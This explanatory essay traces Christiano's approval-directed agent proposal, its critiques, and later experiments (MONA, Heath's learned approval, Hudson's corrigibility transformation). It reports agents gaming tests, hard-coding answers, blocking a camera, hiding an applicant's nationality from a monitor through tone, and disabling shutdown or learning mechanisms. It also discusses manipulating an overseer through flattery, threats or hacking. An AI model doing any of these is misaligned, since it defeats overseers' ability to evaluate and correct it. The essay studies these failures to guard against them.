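TAMER and COACH learn from a trainer's immediate reactions, so a trainer who is distracted or has misjudged the agent teaches it the wrong thing. Paul Christiano proposed an agent that relies on a person's considered judgment instead. His essay appeared on 1 December 2014, and the website Arbital later hosted it with his other writing on AI control. The Arbital version, *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on predictions of his ratings.

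### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Let *V*(a) be Hugh's considered rating of action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. Arthur's rule is

a = argmax E[*V*(a)]

where E is the average over everything Arthur thinks Hugh might say. If Arthur thinks Hugh is equally likely to rate an action 0.9 or 0.3, the action scores 0.6.

A goal-directed agent evaluates outcomes instead. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines *U*(w) as how good he would judge a possible world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. An agent with this goal would choose

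a = argmax E[*U*(w) | do(a)]

which is the action with the best average result, counting every world that might follow from it. To calculate this, the agent needs probabilities for possible worlds and an account of what it means for an action to bring one about. Christiano did not want to commit an AI system to his own answers to these questions. If the system predicts his judgment of an action, he can leave the answers to the process of reflection behind that judgment.

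Arthur's choices still take account of consequences, because Hugh thinks about them. If Arthur manages Hugh's money, and Hugh would rather it paid into his pension than bought him a boat, Arthur pays into the pension without adding up any future rewards.

The two rules lead to different choices when Hugh would misjudge the consequences. Suppose Arthur is playing chess and calculates that sacrificing its queen wins 90% of the time, while a quiet move wins 60%. Even after an hour's thought, Hugh would consider the sacrifice a blunder and rate it 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the quiet move. An agent with the goal of winning would sacrifice the queen, but Arthur plays the quiet move because Hugh would rate it higher.

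A reader commenting on *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano's overview of his writing from this period, asked how Arthur would differ from a copy of Hugh's mind running on a computer. Christiano replied that Arthur doesn't simulate Hugh any more than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe; both make predictions as well as they can. A developer could therefore build a crude approval-directed agent right away and improve it, without waiting for technology that can copy a mind.

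### The weaker of Arthur and Hugh

The chess example shows the proposal's main drawback, which Christiano admits near the start of the essay. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. If Hugh is the weaker chess player, Arthur cannot use its extra skill.

Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might want such an agent anyway. The ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once while he relaxes. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than would be worthwhile in practice, and can use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight.

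Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choice of which line of play to examine next, rather than the move it ends up playing. If Arthur makes a billion such choices a second, and the imagined Hugh considers each for an hour, every second of play draws on more than 100,000 years of imagined thought. Christiano expected such a system to be much smarter than Hugh. It might discover the queen sacrifice through a long series of steps that each look sensible to Hugh.

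This is plausible for chess, where a person can understand each of the many steps in a program's search. It is less clear for skills that nobody knows how to break down. Christiano was "cautiously optimistic", but one of his three main concerns was that the agent might need an extremely powerful overseer to be as useful as a goal-directed one. The difficulty remains in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), where, for example, an AI system inventing nanotechnology considers plans its overseer cannot understand.

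### What the overseer has to know

Christiano related his proposal to indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing how to find out what is good instead of describing it directly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom offers this approach because people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest.

Christiano had already tried to make the idea precise. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes his version, in which the AI system's goals depend on a virtual human who has a large amount of computing power and can copy himself. This human is defined mathematically as the simplest system that matches detailed data about a real person. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) did not consider this an adequate solution, but he knew of no earlier precisely specified goal that would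 not obviously lead to terrible results.

The virtual human has to judge whole futures. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the original proposal, Christiano points out that a future may last for billions of years and contain worlds as alien to people today as today's world would be to the first farmers. To evaluate such a future, someone would probably have to learn more than humanity knows and become a radically different person. Evaluating an action is less demanding, because the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows but nothing more.

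Christiano gives the example of a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose Arthur's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. If Hugh uses the same evidence and thinks for at least as long as Arthur, he will rate opening A above opening B, even without knowing where the diamond is. Arthur will then open A, just as an agent that wanted the diamond would.

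Now suppose Arthur has also weighed the boxes and is 90% sure the diamond is in B, but Hugh's judgment ignores the weighing. Hugh would still prefer A, so Arthur opens A despite what it knows. The overseer therefore needs to know what the agent knows. This is easier than knowing enough to judge whole futures, but it gets harder as the agent learns more.

Christiano also worried that someone who thought about a question for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced they were living in a simulation. He considered this a severe problem for his 2012 proposal but a much smaller one for Arthur, because a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would probably not change Hugh's values much, and Arthur could predict the result more easily.

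### Why Christiano expected milder mistakes

An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it and, like the office robot in the discussion of Shah's essays, may have reason to block anyone who tries. Designers can also lock in other mistakes, such as a bad way of handling infinite values. For example, if an agent prefers any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit, a stranger could take all its money by promising an infinite reward. Arthur would instead predict Hugh's opinion of the deal, and Hugh can see that paying is absurd even if he cannot state the correct rule.

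Arthur can also change its own reasoning, its way of making decisions and its overseer if Hugh would approve. Christiano concluded that the design requires only "extremely minimal commitments". That is true if Hugh would recognize a flaw in the design and Arthur can predict that he would. But the definition of Hugh's approval is an early commitment. If the designers get it wrong, Arthur will correct it only if the wrongly defined Hugh would approve of the correction.

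Christiano's later essay applies the same argument to switching an agent off. Suppose Hugh firmly tells Arthur to stop, but Arthur believes it could serve him better by continuing. Arthur stops if Hugh would rate stopping higher. Christiano allows that Hugh might make an exception in an extreme case, but only if he thought Arthur's information was good enough to justify it. An approval-directed office robot would likewise see that its owner disapproves of disabling the learning system, and it would not consider the points it stood to lose over the next nine hours.

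Christiano also thought that small mistakes in specifying the agent would do little damage. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions only superficially, Arthur would do careless work rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. People would soon notice the carelessness unless Hugh had approved of hiding it. Even if Arthur understood Hugh poorly, it could learn simple generalizations, such as that Hugh usually disapproves of actions that take control away from him.

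The argument is convincing for careless ratings in general but weaker for rare, serious errors. Arthur takes the highest-rated action, so it favors any action Hugh overrates. Suppose it has 10,000 options, and Hugh would judge all but one correctly. The exception is a harmful action that he misunderstands and rates 1. If nothing else scores 1, Arthur takes the harmful action, even though Hugh is right about 99.99% of the options.

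Christiano recognized that an agent might find and exploit such errors. He proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would look for actions in ways Hugh approves of and would not search for flaws in Hugh's ratings. He gave an example from his own programming, a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labeled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, or to request more labels when it was unsure.

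An approval-directed agent cannot check every internal step for approval. A computer has to move data around to predict what Hugh would approve of, so it cannot first check whether he approves of moving the data. At that level, the program follows its instructions, as a goal-directed program does. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent like this without introducing goals inside it.

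Christiano also identified a more serious failure, in which the specification accidentally picks out another intelligent being instead of Hugh. That being might approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh, so that Hugh would not notice and fix the mistake. Christiano thought this unlikely because a failed description of Hugh would probably not describe another mind of similar intelligence.

### Raising the limit together

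Hugh does not have to start as a powerful overseer. Arthur can advise him as he rates actions, help him define a better overseer, or oversee a more capable successor. In the diamond example, Arthur might tell Hugh what it learned by weighing the boxes. Hugh would then prefer box B, and Arthur could act on what it knows. Christiano described this as a kind of bootstrapping, because an Arthur that helps with the ratings is maximizing the approval that Hugh and Arthur give together.

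The same arrangement reappears in the recursive reward modeling that Shah cited. Christiano expected the process to reach the desired result if simple overseers approved of more powerful ones and could recognize real improvements. The second condition is hard to meet, because a bad overseer might approve of a worse one. If each of ten upgrades has a 5% chance of introducing a serious mistake that nobody catches, the chance of completing all ten without one is about 60%. Christiano replied that small changes are easier to predict than large ones, and that people have better assistants to help them with each change than they had for the last.

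### Three ways to define approval

Christiano did not know what advanced AI would look like, so he assumed that a black box did the difficult work. He then sketched how a programmer could use it to define Hugh's approval, starting with the easiest box to work with.

When the box is a question-answering system, it can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each action, the programmer asks how Hugh would rate it from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. To get a more powerful overseer, the programmer only has to reword the question, for instance by giving Hugh a week and ten assistants. The design depends on the system interpreting words such as "Hugh" and "good" as the programmer does.

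At the other extreme, the box can assign probabilities only to precise mathematical statements, such as the claim that a certain algorithm produces a certain output. The programmer must then write Hugh's approval after reflection as an algorithm, even though nobody can run it. Arthur would estimate its output as a mathematician might guess the result of a calculation too long to carry out. Christiano had worked on such definitions, including the one from 2012, and was "pretty hesitant" about them, but he found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall between this and ordinary language.

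**A learner from examples.** Christiano considered this harder still, because the box only receives examples and predicts new ones. Hugh's approval has to be defined by ratings he actually enters. At each step *T*, Arthur does the following:

1. It takes the action a with the highest expected value of approval_*T*(a).
2. It records what its sensors observe.
3. It updates its model with any ratings Hugh has entered.

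Hugh can rate any action at any time step, including actions Arthur did not take. He can also leave most of them unrated.

### Why Arthur would not flatter Hugh

If Arthur learns from examples and is clever enough, it will eventually work out that "approval" means whatever number Hugh enters later. That seems to give Arthur a reason to influence Hugh. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximize its total expected reward, would certainly have such a reason, but Christiano claimed that Arthur would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

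A reader objected that Arthur looked like a version of AIXI that plans only one step ahead, which would still seize control of the ratings if it could do so in a single step. Christiano replied with an example. Suppose one action causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates another action 0.1 higher than that one. The first could be flattering him and the second doing useful work. With a starting rating of 0.5 for flattery, his ratings would be

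| | Rating of flattery | Rating of work |
|---|---|---|
| If Arthur works | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| If Arthur flatters him | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent that wants a high rating flatters Hugh, because it would receive 0.7 for flattery and 0.6 for work. Arthur instead compares the ratings within a row. It may not know which row will apply, since that depends on its own decision, but it chooses to work because work is rated 0.1 higher than flattery in both rows.

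This is why Hugh has to rate actions that Arthur did not take. If he rated only what Arthur did, the records would contain 0.7 for flattery and 0.6 for work. A learner that took these numbers at face value would conclude that Hugh preferred flattery.

The example is a favorable one because flattery does not change which action Hugh prefers. The reader suggested a harder case, in which Arthur could show Hugh an argument that would give him alien values and make him approve highly of Arthur. Suppose that Hugh would normally rate showing the argument 0.1 and staying silent 0.9, but that after reading it he would rate them 1 and 0. A one-step reward maximizer compares 1 with 0.9 and shows him the argument. If *h* is the probability Arthur assigns to Hugh having read the argument by the time he enters his ratings, its two options score

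showing the argument: 0.1 × (1 − *h*) + 1 × *h* = 0.1 + 0.9*h*

staying silent: 0.9 × (1 − *h*) + 0 × *h* = 0.9 − 0.9*h*

Arthur stays silent if *h* is below about 44%. Above that, it shows Hugh the argument, so its expectation that Hugh will be corrupted is self-fulfilling. Christiano accepted that Arthur might do either, and relied more on two other protections. People could limit Arthur to actions so small that no single one could take over the rating process. They could also define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. In this example, that definition makes *h* equal to 0, so silence scores 0.9 and showing the argument scores 0.1.

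Christiano's claim that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh is therefore too strong for the learner as he first described it. The narrower claim that Arthur gains nothing from merely making Hugh more generous is better supported. Christiano wrote that he would not want to use this version when the stakes were high. In notes he later added to the essay, however, he said that approval-direction could work with systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. He considered this most similar to learning from examples, the sketch he had been least comfortable with, so that sketch became the most relevant.

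### Crossing the bridge

Even if Arthur predicts ratings well, Hugh can give it the wrong incentives. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge is safe.

Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. Crossing is best if the bridge is safe, and a detour is best otherwise. Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so it crosses. It would cross at any risk of collapse below 50%, because the ratings contain no information about how bad a collapse would be.

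One remedy is for ratings to reflect the value of the consequences. For example, a safe crossing could be worth 1, the detour 0.9 and a collapse −100. Adding 100 to each number and dividing by 101 fits them onto Hugh's scale from 0 to 1.

| | Value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Collapse | −100 | 0 |

Crossing now has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.990, and the detour has 0.999. Arthur takes the detour, and would cross only if the risk were below about one in a thousand.

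The two scores differ by only 0.009, so if Arthur underestimated Hugh's rating of the detour by 0.01, it would drive onto the bridge. When the same scale covers both disasters and small delays, ordinary options get nearly equal scores, so Arthur's predictions have to be very accurate.

Christiano's other remedy leaves a much larger margin. Hugh can give the top rating to whichever action was best given what Arthur knew. He would then rate the detour 1 and the crossing 0 even if he knew the bridge was sound, because Arthur did not know it. This requires Hugh to understand what Arthur was thinking and what possibilities it was considering. Christiano suggested giving Hugh enough time and resources to do so, or having Arthur think in ways that Hugh can still follow. He thought Hugh should probably use both remedies.

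Arthur could also call Hugh, who knows the answer. If the delay makes calling worth 0.95 on the original scale, the call's rating is about 0.9995, slightly higher than the detour's. LookOut also had to choose between acting and asking, but here Hugh's predicted rating determines the value of asking.

Christiano wanted Hugh to approve of some questions even when Arthur already knew the answer. In high-stakes situations, Hugh should sometimes require such questions, so that Arthur will also ask when it only thinks it knows what he wants. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Arthur could be certain about the bridge and still call Hugh, because it predicts he would want the call. This guards against overconfidence about the bridge, but not about when Hugh wants to be consulted.

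### How close it is to TAMER

TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted human reward, a = argmax *Ĥ*(s, a), which is nearly the same as Arthur's rule of choosing the action with the highest expected rating, a = argmax E[*V*(a)]. Both agents are myopic and leave it to the person to consider long-term effects. Knox and Stone published TAMER in 2008, six years before Christiano's essay.

TAMER predicts the feedback of a trainer who has just watched the agent act, while Arthur predicts what Hugh would decide after hours of thought. A TAMER trainer who had to use numbers between −1 and 1 might naturally give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −1 for a collapse. Crossing would then average 0.98, and the agent would learn to cross. To prevent this, the trainer would have to rate the detour almost as highly as a safe crossing, which people are unlikely to do in the moment.

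TAMER also learns only from the actions the agent takes. If an action put the trainer in a generous mood, TAMER would treat the higher reward as a measure of how good the action was. This is very unlikely in Tetris, where placing a piece has little effect on the trainer's values, but Christiano had far more capable agents in mind.

Hugh has less work than a TAMER trainer. Arthur needs evaluations just as detailed, but Hugh does not have to provide most of them, so he avoids the micromanagement that Knox and colleagues described. Arthur instead has to predict the opinions of someone who may never have considered the question. Knox and Stone could test their predictions against real button presses, but Christiano's essay contains no experiment. Nobody can directly check a prediction of what Hugh would think after considering a question for a few hours unless he does so.

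Knox and Stone mainly wanted agents to learn faster from people who could not program them, but they saw that a trainer's judgment could also define the task. Their example was driving, where it is hard to write a single reward for staying on the road, avoiding obstacles and going fast. They noted that the right behavior for an agent that serves people may depend on whom it serves. Christiano wanted an alternative to powerful agents with goals of their own, so he had to consider whether the agent might deceive its overseer or resist correction, problems that do not arise in Knox and Stone's 2008 paper.

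Christiano's essay discusses Bostrom and AIXI but does not mention TAMER or its authors. When a reader asked about learning preferences over actions, Christiano compared the idea to programs that learn Go by predicting human moves and to inverse reinforcement learning. Nothing in the essay or his replies to readers indicates that he took the rule from TAMER, though he may have known about it.

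## Does approval-direction avoid the dangers of goals?

Critics of Christiano's proposal found three ways the dangers of goals might return. Arthur might pursue goals while working out what Hugh would approve of, it might find actions that look good to Hugh but are harmful, and it might know things Hugh cannot understand. Christiano replied in essays and online discussions, many from 2015 and 2016, and changed the proposal as he did so. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind trained agents with a closely related rule, so there is now some experimental evidence.

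### Goals inside the predictor

If Arthur runs a long calculation because it expects the result to improve its prediction of Hugh's ratings, it has pursued a goal, even if it then takes the action Hugh would rate highest. A program with the goal of accurate prediction might also have reason to acquire more computers or make Hugh easier to predict.

Christiano replied that Arthur could run the calculation because Hugh would rate that choice highly. If Hugh's judgments are coherent, steps he approves of individually will lead to overall behavior he approves of. This condition is demanding, since a manager might approve fifty small cost cuts in a factory one at a time and then be horrified by the product.

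Checking an operation for approval takes further operations, and checking those too would never end, so at the lowest level Arthur follows simple rules. Christiano pointed out that Arthur's designers can choose rules that tend to produce approved behavior, as the designers of a chess program choose rules that tend to produce good moves.

This ends the regress, but a lot then depends on how the rules are chosen. People who write the rules themselves can consider each one. But if a training process selects rules by how highly people rate the final actions, nobody has approved the rules themselves, and some may amount to a search for high ratings by any means.

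About a year after the original essay, Christiano compared two standards for the parts of such a system. Designers could build each part *i* to raise *V*, Hugh's approval of the final action, or *V*ᵢ, his approval of what that part does. Suppose one part of Arthur chooses which documents to read before recommending a mortgage. It might raise *V* by choosing documents that make the recommendation easy to defend, but it raises *V*ᵢ by choosing the documents Hugh would want it to read.

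Christiano preferred separate approval for each part, but acknowledged that existing training methods might be too crude for this. They adjust every part by working backward from the final score, which can amount to rewarding each part for raising *V*. He thought even this was unlikely to be dangerous, because a mistaken internal goal would have to cause irreversible trouble while the system was working out a single action. The only possible exception he offered was extortion. For example, an outsider might use threats to make the part that manages the system's memory forget a critical fact.

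Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, raised a harder version of the problem in a discussion on Arbital. To predict what a person will conclude after two weeks of work on a mathematical question, a program has to decide which smaller questions are worth pursuing. A program that can do this plans about as well as the person does. Taylor worried that such a program might be good at planning but mediocre at working out the person's goal. It might predict people well during training and later produce an excellent plan for the wrong objective.

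Christiano largely accepted the premise, agreeing that a system able to predict intelligent behavior would probably reason about consequences internally, and that if a brute-force search produced this reasoning, it might work in ways nobody understood. But he thought that a system that defers to people could safely use mistaken principles of reasoning for a while, because people would correct them. That answers worries about subtle errors in the theory of rational choice, but not Taylor's example, in which the hidden planning might end the deference.

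### Actions that only look good

When the original essay reappeared online in 2018, a reader imagined an unlimited computer that describes every possible action to a simulated Hugh and takes the one he rates highest. Such a search would eventually find a description that brainwashes him into approving. Christiano replied that the agent would find manipulative sequences of actions only if Hugh rated whole sequences, and that the harm would come from describing them to Hugh, not from carrying them out. But he agreed that any long enough search will find actions Hugh misjudges. He said Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions.

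By then, Christiano had extended his argument that Arthur could understand Hugh poorly and still be safe. It now covered imitators, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, as well as approval-directed agents. He called them all "act-based" because they rely on people's short-term preferences about what to do next. He argued that if such an agent is roughly right about people, it will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will correct its remaining mistakes. He pictured the right behavior as surrounded by a huge crater of good-enough behaviors that all eventually lead to the same place.

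Ryan Carey objected that this is true of actions like those people take, but not necessarily of actions that a search picks out as the best. In the earlier example, Hugh gives the top rating to one harmful action out of 10,000. An agent that always took the highest-rated action would take the harmful one every time, while an agent that chose at random among the 100 highest-rated actions would take it 1% of the time. Carey's objection is therefore weaker against imitators than against approval-directed agents, which by definition choose the highest-rated action.

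Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that an agent would land in the crater at all. As Christiano summarized the objection, a program that learns to predict people might settle on a general theory, such as that people take and approve of actions that maximize expected utility, for some definition of utility. It might then predict that people would approve of an irreversible action that kills them, because that action scores best by the definition it has learned.

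Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction and that the program would have plenty of evidence against it. People have already said that such an action would be a catastrophe, so the program only has to learn how what people say relates to what they do. Taken literally, the theory also fails to predict even a single human decision in ordinary life. In the strange case, the program only needs to detect that its generalizations conflict and that it is uncertain, and it does not need to predict correctly.

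Uncertainty protects Arthur to some extent. If Arthur gives a probability of 10% to a theory on which Hugh would rate a drastic action 1, and 90% to theories on which he would rate it 0, the action has an expected rating of 0.1, which is lower than that of almost any ordinary action. The protection fails if Arthur is confident in the wrong theory. The problem Carey raised makes this worse, because an agent that takes the action with the highest predicted rating will tend to choose actions whose ratings it has most overestimated.

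Suppose a user tells a system to paint all the cars pink. Christiano wanted the system to treat this instruction as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and to learn from people that large side effects count against a step. He thought that how hard this would be to learn was an empirical question, but Yudkowsky replied that the answer might come too late. Tests on simple systems would not settle what a far more capable system would do. If the simple systems failed, Christiano could still expect better predictors to do well, and if they succeeded, Yudkowsky could say that the test had been too much like the training.

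### An overseer who cannot keep up

Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, but Christiano did not think users had to match the agents exactly. A person might take a few days to evaluate a decision that a system makes in seconds, and could get help from other act-based agents or from trusted people, such as the engineers at a large company. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when all present thinking about AI would be obsolete.

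More time doesn't help if the system cannot explain its reasons. In Christiano's example, it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to train it to explain to a person why a particular motor command is right. The operator can skip the explanation and rate the flight. Explanations matter, and an overseer most needs to understand the system, when a person cannot tell whether it has succeeded, when the task takes a very long time, or when letting the system try would give it a chance to interfere with the evaluation.

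By 2016, Christiano had replaced the black box of his 2014 proposal with a design that he said a programmer could write with existing tools. A learning program proposes each action, and the system usually takes it without review. Occasionally the system instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1 with the help of as many automated assistants as necessary. The program learns to choose the actions that would score highest if the operator reviewed them. A second learning program can point out faults in the first one's proposals.

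Using real scores made the idea testable, but the operator no longer had unlimited time, as the imagined Hugh did. The reviews also do more to teach the system than to stop harmful actions. If the operator reviews one action in a thousand, a new kind of harmful action has a 99.9% chance of going ahead the first time the system proposes it.

Christiano also changed his mind about training. In 2014, he argued that a search that judges candidate agents only by their outward behavior probably couldn't produce an approval-directed one, but he later thought it probably could. His main priority became handling that case or identifying the exact obstacle to it. He also dropped one safeguard, a slightly less intelligent program that screened everything the learning programs sent to the operator. The learning programs might find ways to communicate with the screening program, so its lower intelligence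 didn't guarantee safety.

Christiano acknowledged the risk of manipulation. If one program lies to the operator, another can expose the lie. But there may be no opportunity for a rebuttal if a program threatens the operator or hacks the operator's computer to register approval directly. Christiano said it was unclear how well the design would resist such attacks once the systems were much more intelligent than their users. He thought that approval of internal steps might help too, because people could disapprove of a search for security holes before it found any.

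### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a close descendant of the proposal at Google DeepMind, with Shah as senior author. In a blog post with the same short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that the approval signal draws on Christiano's proposals for approval-directed agents.

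The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, at least two steps earn the reward together though neither would be enough alone. An ordinary reinforcement learner can discover such combinations because it credits each step with the rewards that follow. A MONA agent in state s instead learns to take the action

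a = argmax [*r*ᴵ(s, a) + *r*ᴬ(s, a)]

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must base this estimate on how good the action looks, without observing what it leads to. TAMER also combined a short-sighted agent with a person's far-sighted judgment, but Knox and Stone ignored later rewards so that the agent would interpret praise correctly. Here the purpose is to remove the benefit of plans the overseer doesn't understand.

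In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness and validity but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score, which counted ten times as much, was the share of the tests it passed minus 0.002 per character of code.

Suppose a thorough set of tests earns a reward of 0.1 and the program then earns 0.7, while a trivial set also earns 0.1 but the program then earns 1. Ordinary training credits the trivial tests with 1.1 and the thorough ones with 0.8, so it favors trivial tests. MONA credits both sets with 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier.

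After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, which increased its reward by 0.016. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher scores on the agents' own tests, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the agents had not written.

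This is good evidence that an overseer does not have to detect the trick, because both methods used the same scores and neither penalized poor coverage. However, the setup was partly artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

**Hiding an applicant's nationality.** The same model then reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then decided from the summary alone whether to accept or reject the loan. In this data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

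0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above this limit with almost no penalties from the monitor. They conveyed nationality through tone. The summary for a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 was favorable when the application described the teacher as Welsh and doubtful when it said English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect their scores.

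The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The result shows that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning, but not that a monitor causes it.

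The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and a penalty of 0.01 per move. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so the agent could get more reward by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes in. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and finished. Letting it plan more moves ahead made it more likely to block the camera. With less accurate approval, it needed to plan further ahead to complete the task reliably.

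MONA training was also tested on an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent unlearned the habit. MONA can therefore remove this behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it. But the approval in this experiment came from a program that already performed the task correctly, so the overseer knew what the agent should do before training began.

### What MONA gives up and what it requires

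MONA loses some measured performance by design, because it does not maximize the total reward. It also misses good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. MONA would have difficulty learning such a move, just as Arthur would pass over a queen sacrifice that Hugh considered a mistake.

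The loss in performance depends on the overseer. If the approval accurately measures how well the best possible player would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent plays optimally. If it measures how well a particular expert would do, the agent performs at least as well as that expert and can do better. A MONA agent can therefore outperform the person it learns from, but not by following a long plan that nobody recognizes as good at any step.

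Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It does have an incentive to control the current approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. In this respect it is less protected than Arthur, because it learns from ratings of what it actually does. In the earlier flattery example, it would learn to flatter Hugh if the flattery took effect before he entered the rating.

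MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the stored answer. The penalty for long code, not MONA, removed the incentive to do this. Designers have to choose steps small enough to evaluate, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

Approval must also be independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the result was used as approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model's decisions relied on nationality, even though the summaries didn't state it. Looking at results can therefore restore the incentive that MONA removes, though an overseer who wants accurate approval will be tempted to do so.

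A reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether such agents would learn to impress their judges without accomplishing anything. Shah replied with the example of a fairly weak agent booking a restaurant. An inattentive overseer might mistakenly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. Such correction works when mistakes are visible and reversible. Farquhar and colleagues also concede an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, that an agent might reason about its own goals and use a single action to commit its future selves to them. MONA does not reward this behavior but cannot rule it out.

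In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the approval is learned. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behavior and one to predict whether it belonged to the trick, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
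| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the DeepMind team had released, so they confirm the original results without repeating the training. The agent in the last row trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. The agent never blocked the camera, but it rarely did anything useful, so it had little chance to cheat. Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach it anything. Longer training could make it more useful or bring the cheating back.

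### Letting an agent reject corrections for free

MONA limits what an agent gains from the future, including any gain from blocking a correction. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, addresses blocking directly and tries to keep the performance that short-sighted agents usually lose. The method first lets the agent reject corrections without penalty, then rewards it for not doing so.

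For example, the office robot from the discussion of Shah's essays scored 28 if it allowed the correction and 99 if it first gave up 1 point to disable its learning system. If it can ignore the correction instead, it keeps that point and scores 100.

Hudson then replaces the reward. Let *Q*(s, a, reject) be the total the robot predicts under its original goal if it takes action a and rejects corrections. The new reward is

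*R*(s, a, reject) = *Q*(s, a, reject)

*R*(s, a, accept) = *Q*(s, a, reject) + δ

where δ is a small bonus. The robot receives all of this at once and ignores later rewards. With a bonus of 0.5, its options compare as follows:

| | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy and reject corrections | 100 | 100 |
| Tidy and accept corrections | 28 | 100.5 |
| Disable learning, then reject | 99 | 99 |
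| Disable learning, then accept | 99 | 99.5 |

Under the new goal, the robot tidies and accepts corrections. Its owner's explanation an hour later does not reduce its reward, because the reward never depended on the correction. The idea resembles Christiano's suggestion of defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. In both cases, the agent's score is based on a situation without the influence it might be tempted to exert.

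Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to avoid corrections and leads to the same performance as the original until a correction arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The claim about performance also requires the world to respond to the agent the same way under either goal. Blocking corrections must also carry a penalty. If the robot could disable the learning system without one, both options that accept corrections would score 100.5, and the robot would have no reason to leave the system alone.

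In a small grid experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its destination. One tile could send a legitimate shutdown command and the other an illegitimate one, and the agent could press buttons to disable either tile. An active tile sent its command 90% of the time. With the legitimate tile active, agents trained by the new method accepted a legitimate shutdown in 89% or 92% of 64 runs, depending on whether the other tile was also active. No alternative method exceeded 10%, even one that offered a large bonus for shutting down.

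Another alternative made it impossible for agents to ignore a legitimate command, which gave them a reason to prevent such commands. When only the legitimate tile was active, these agents pressed the button to disable it in about 80% of runs.

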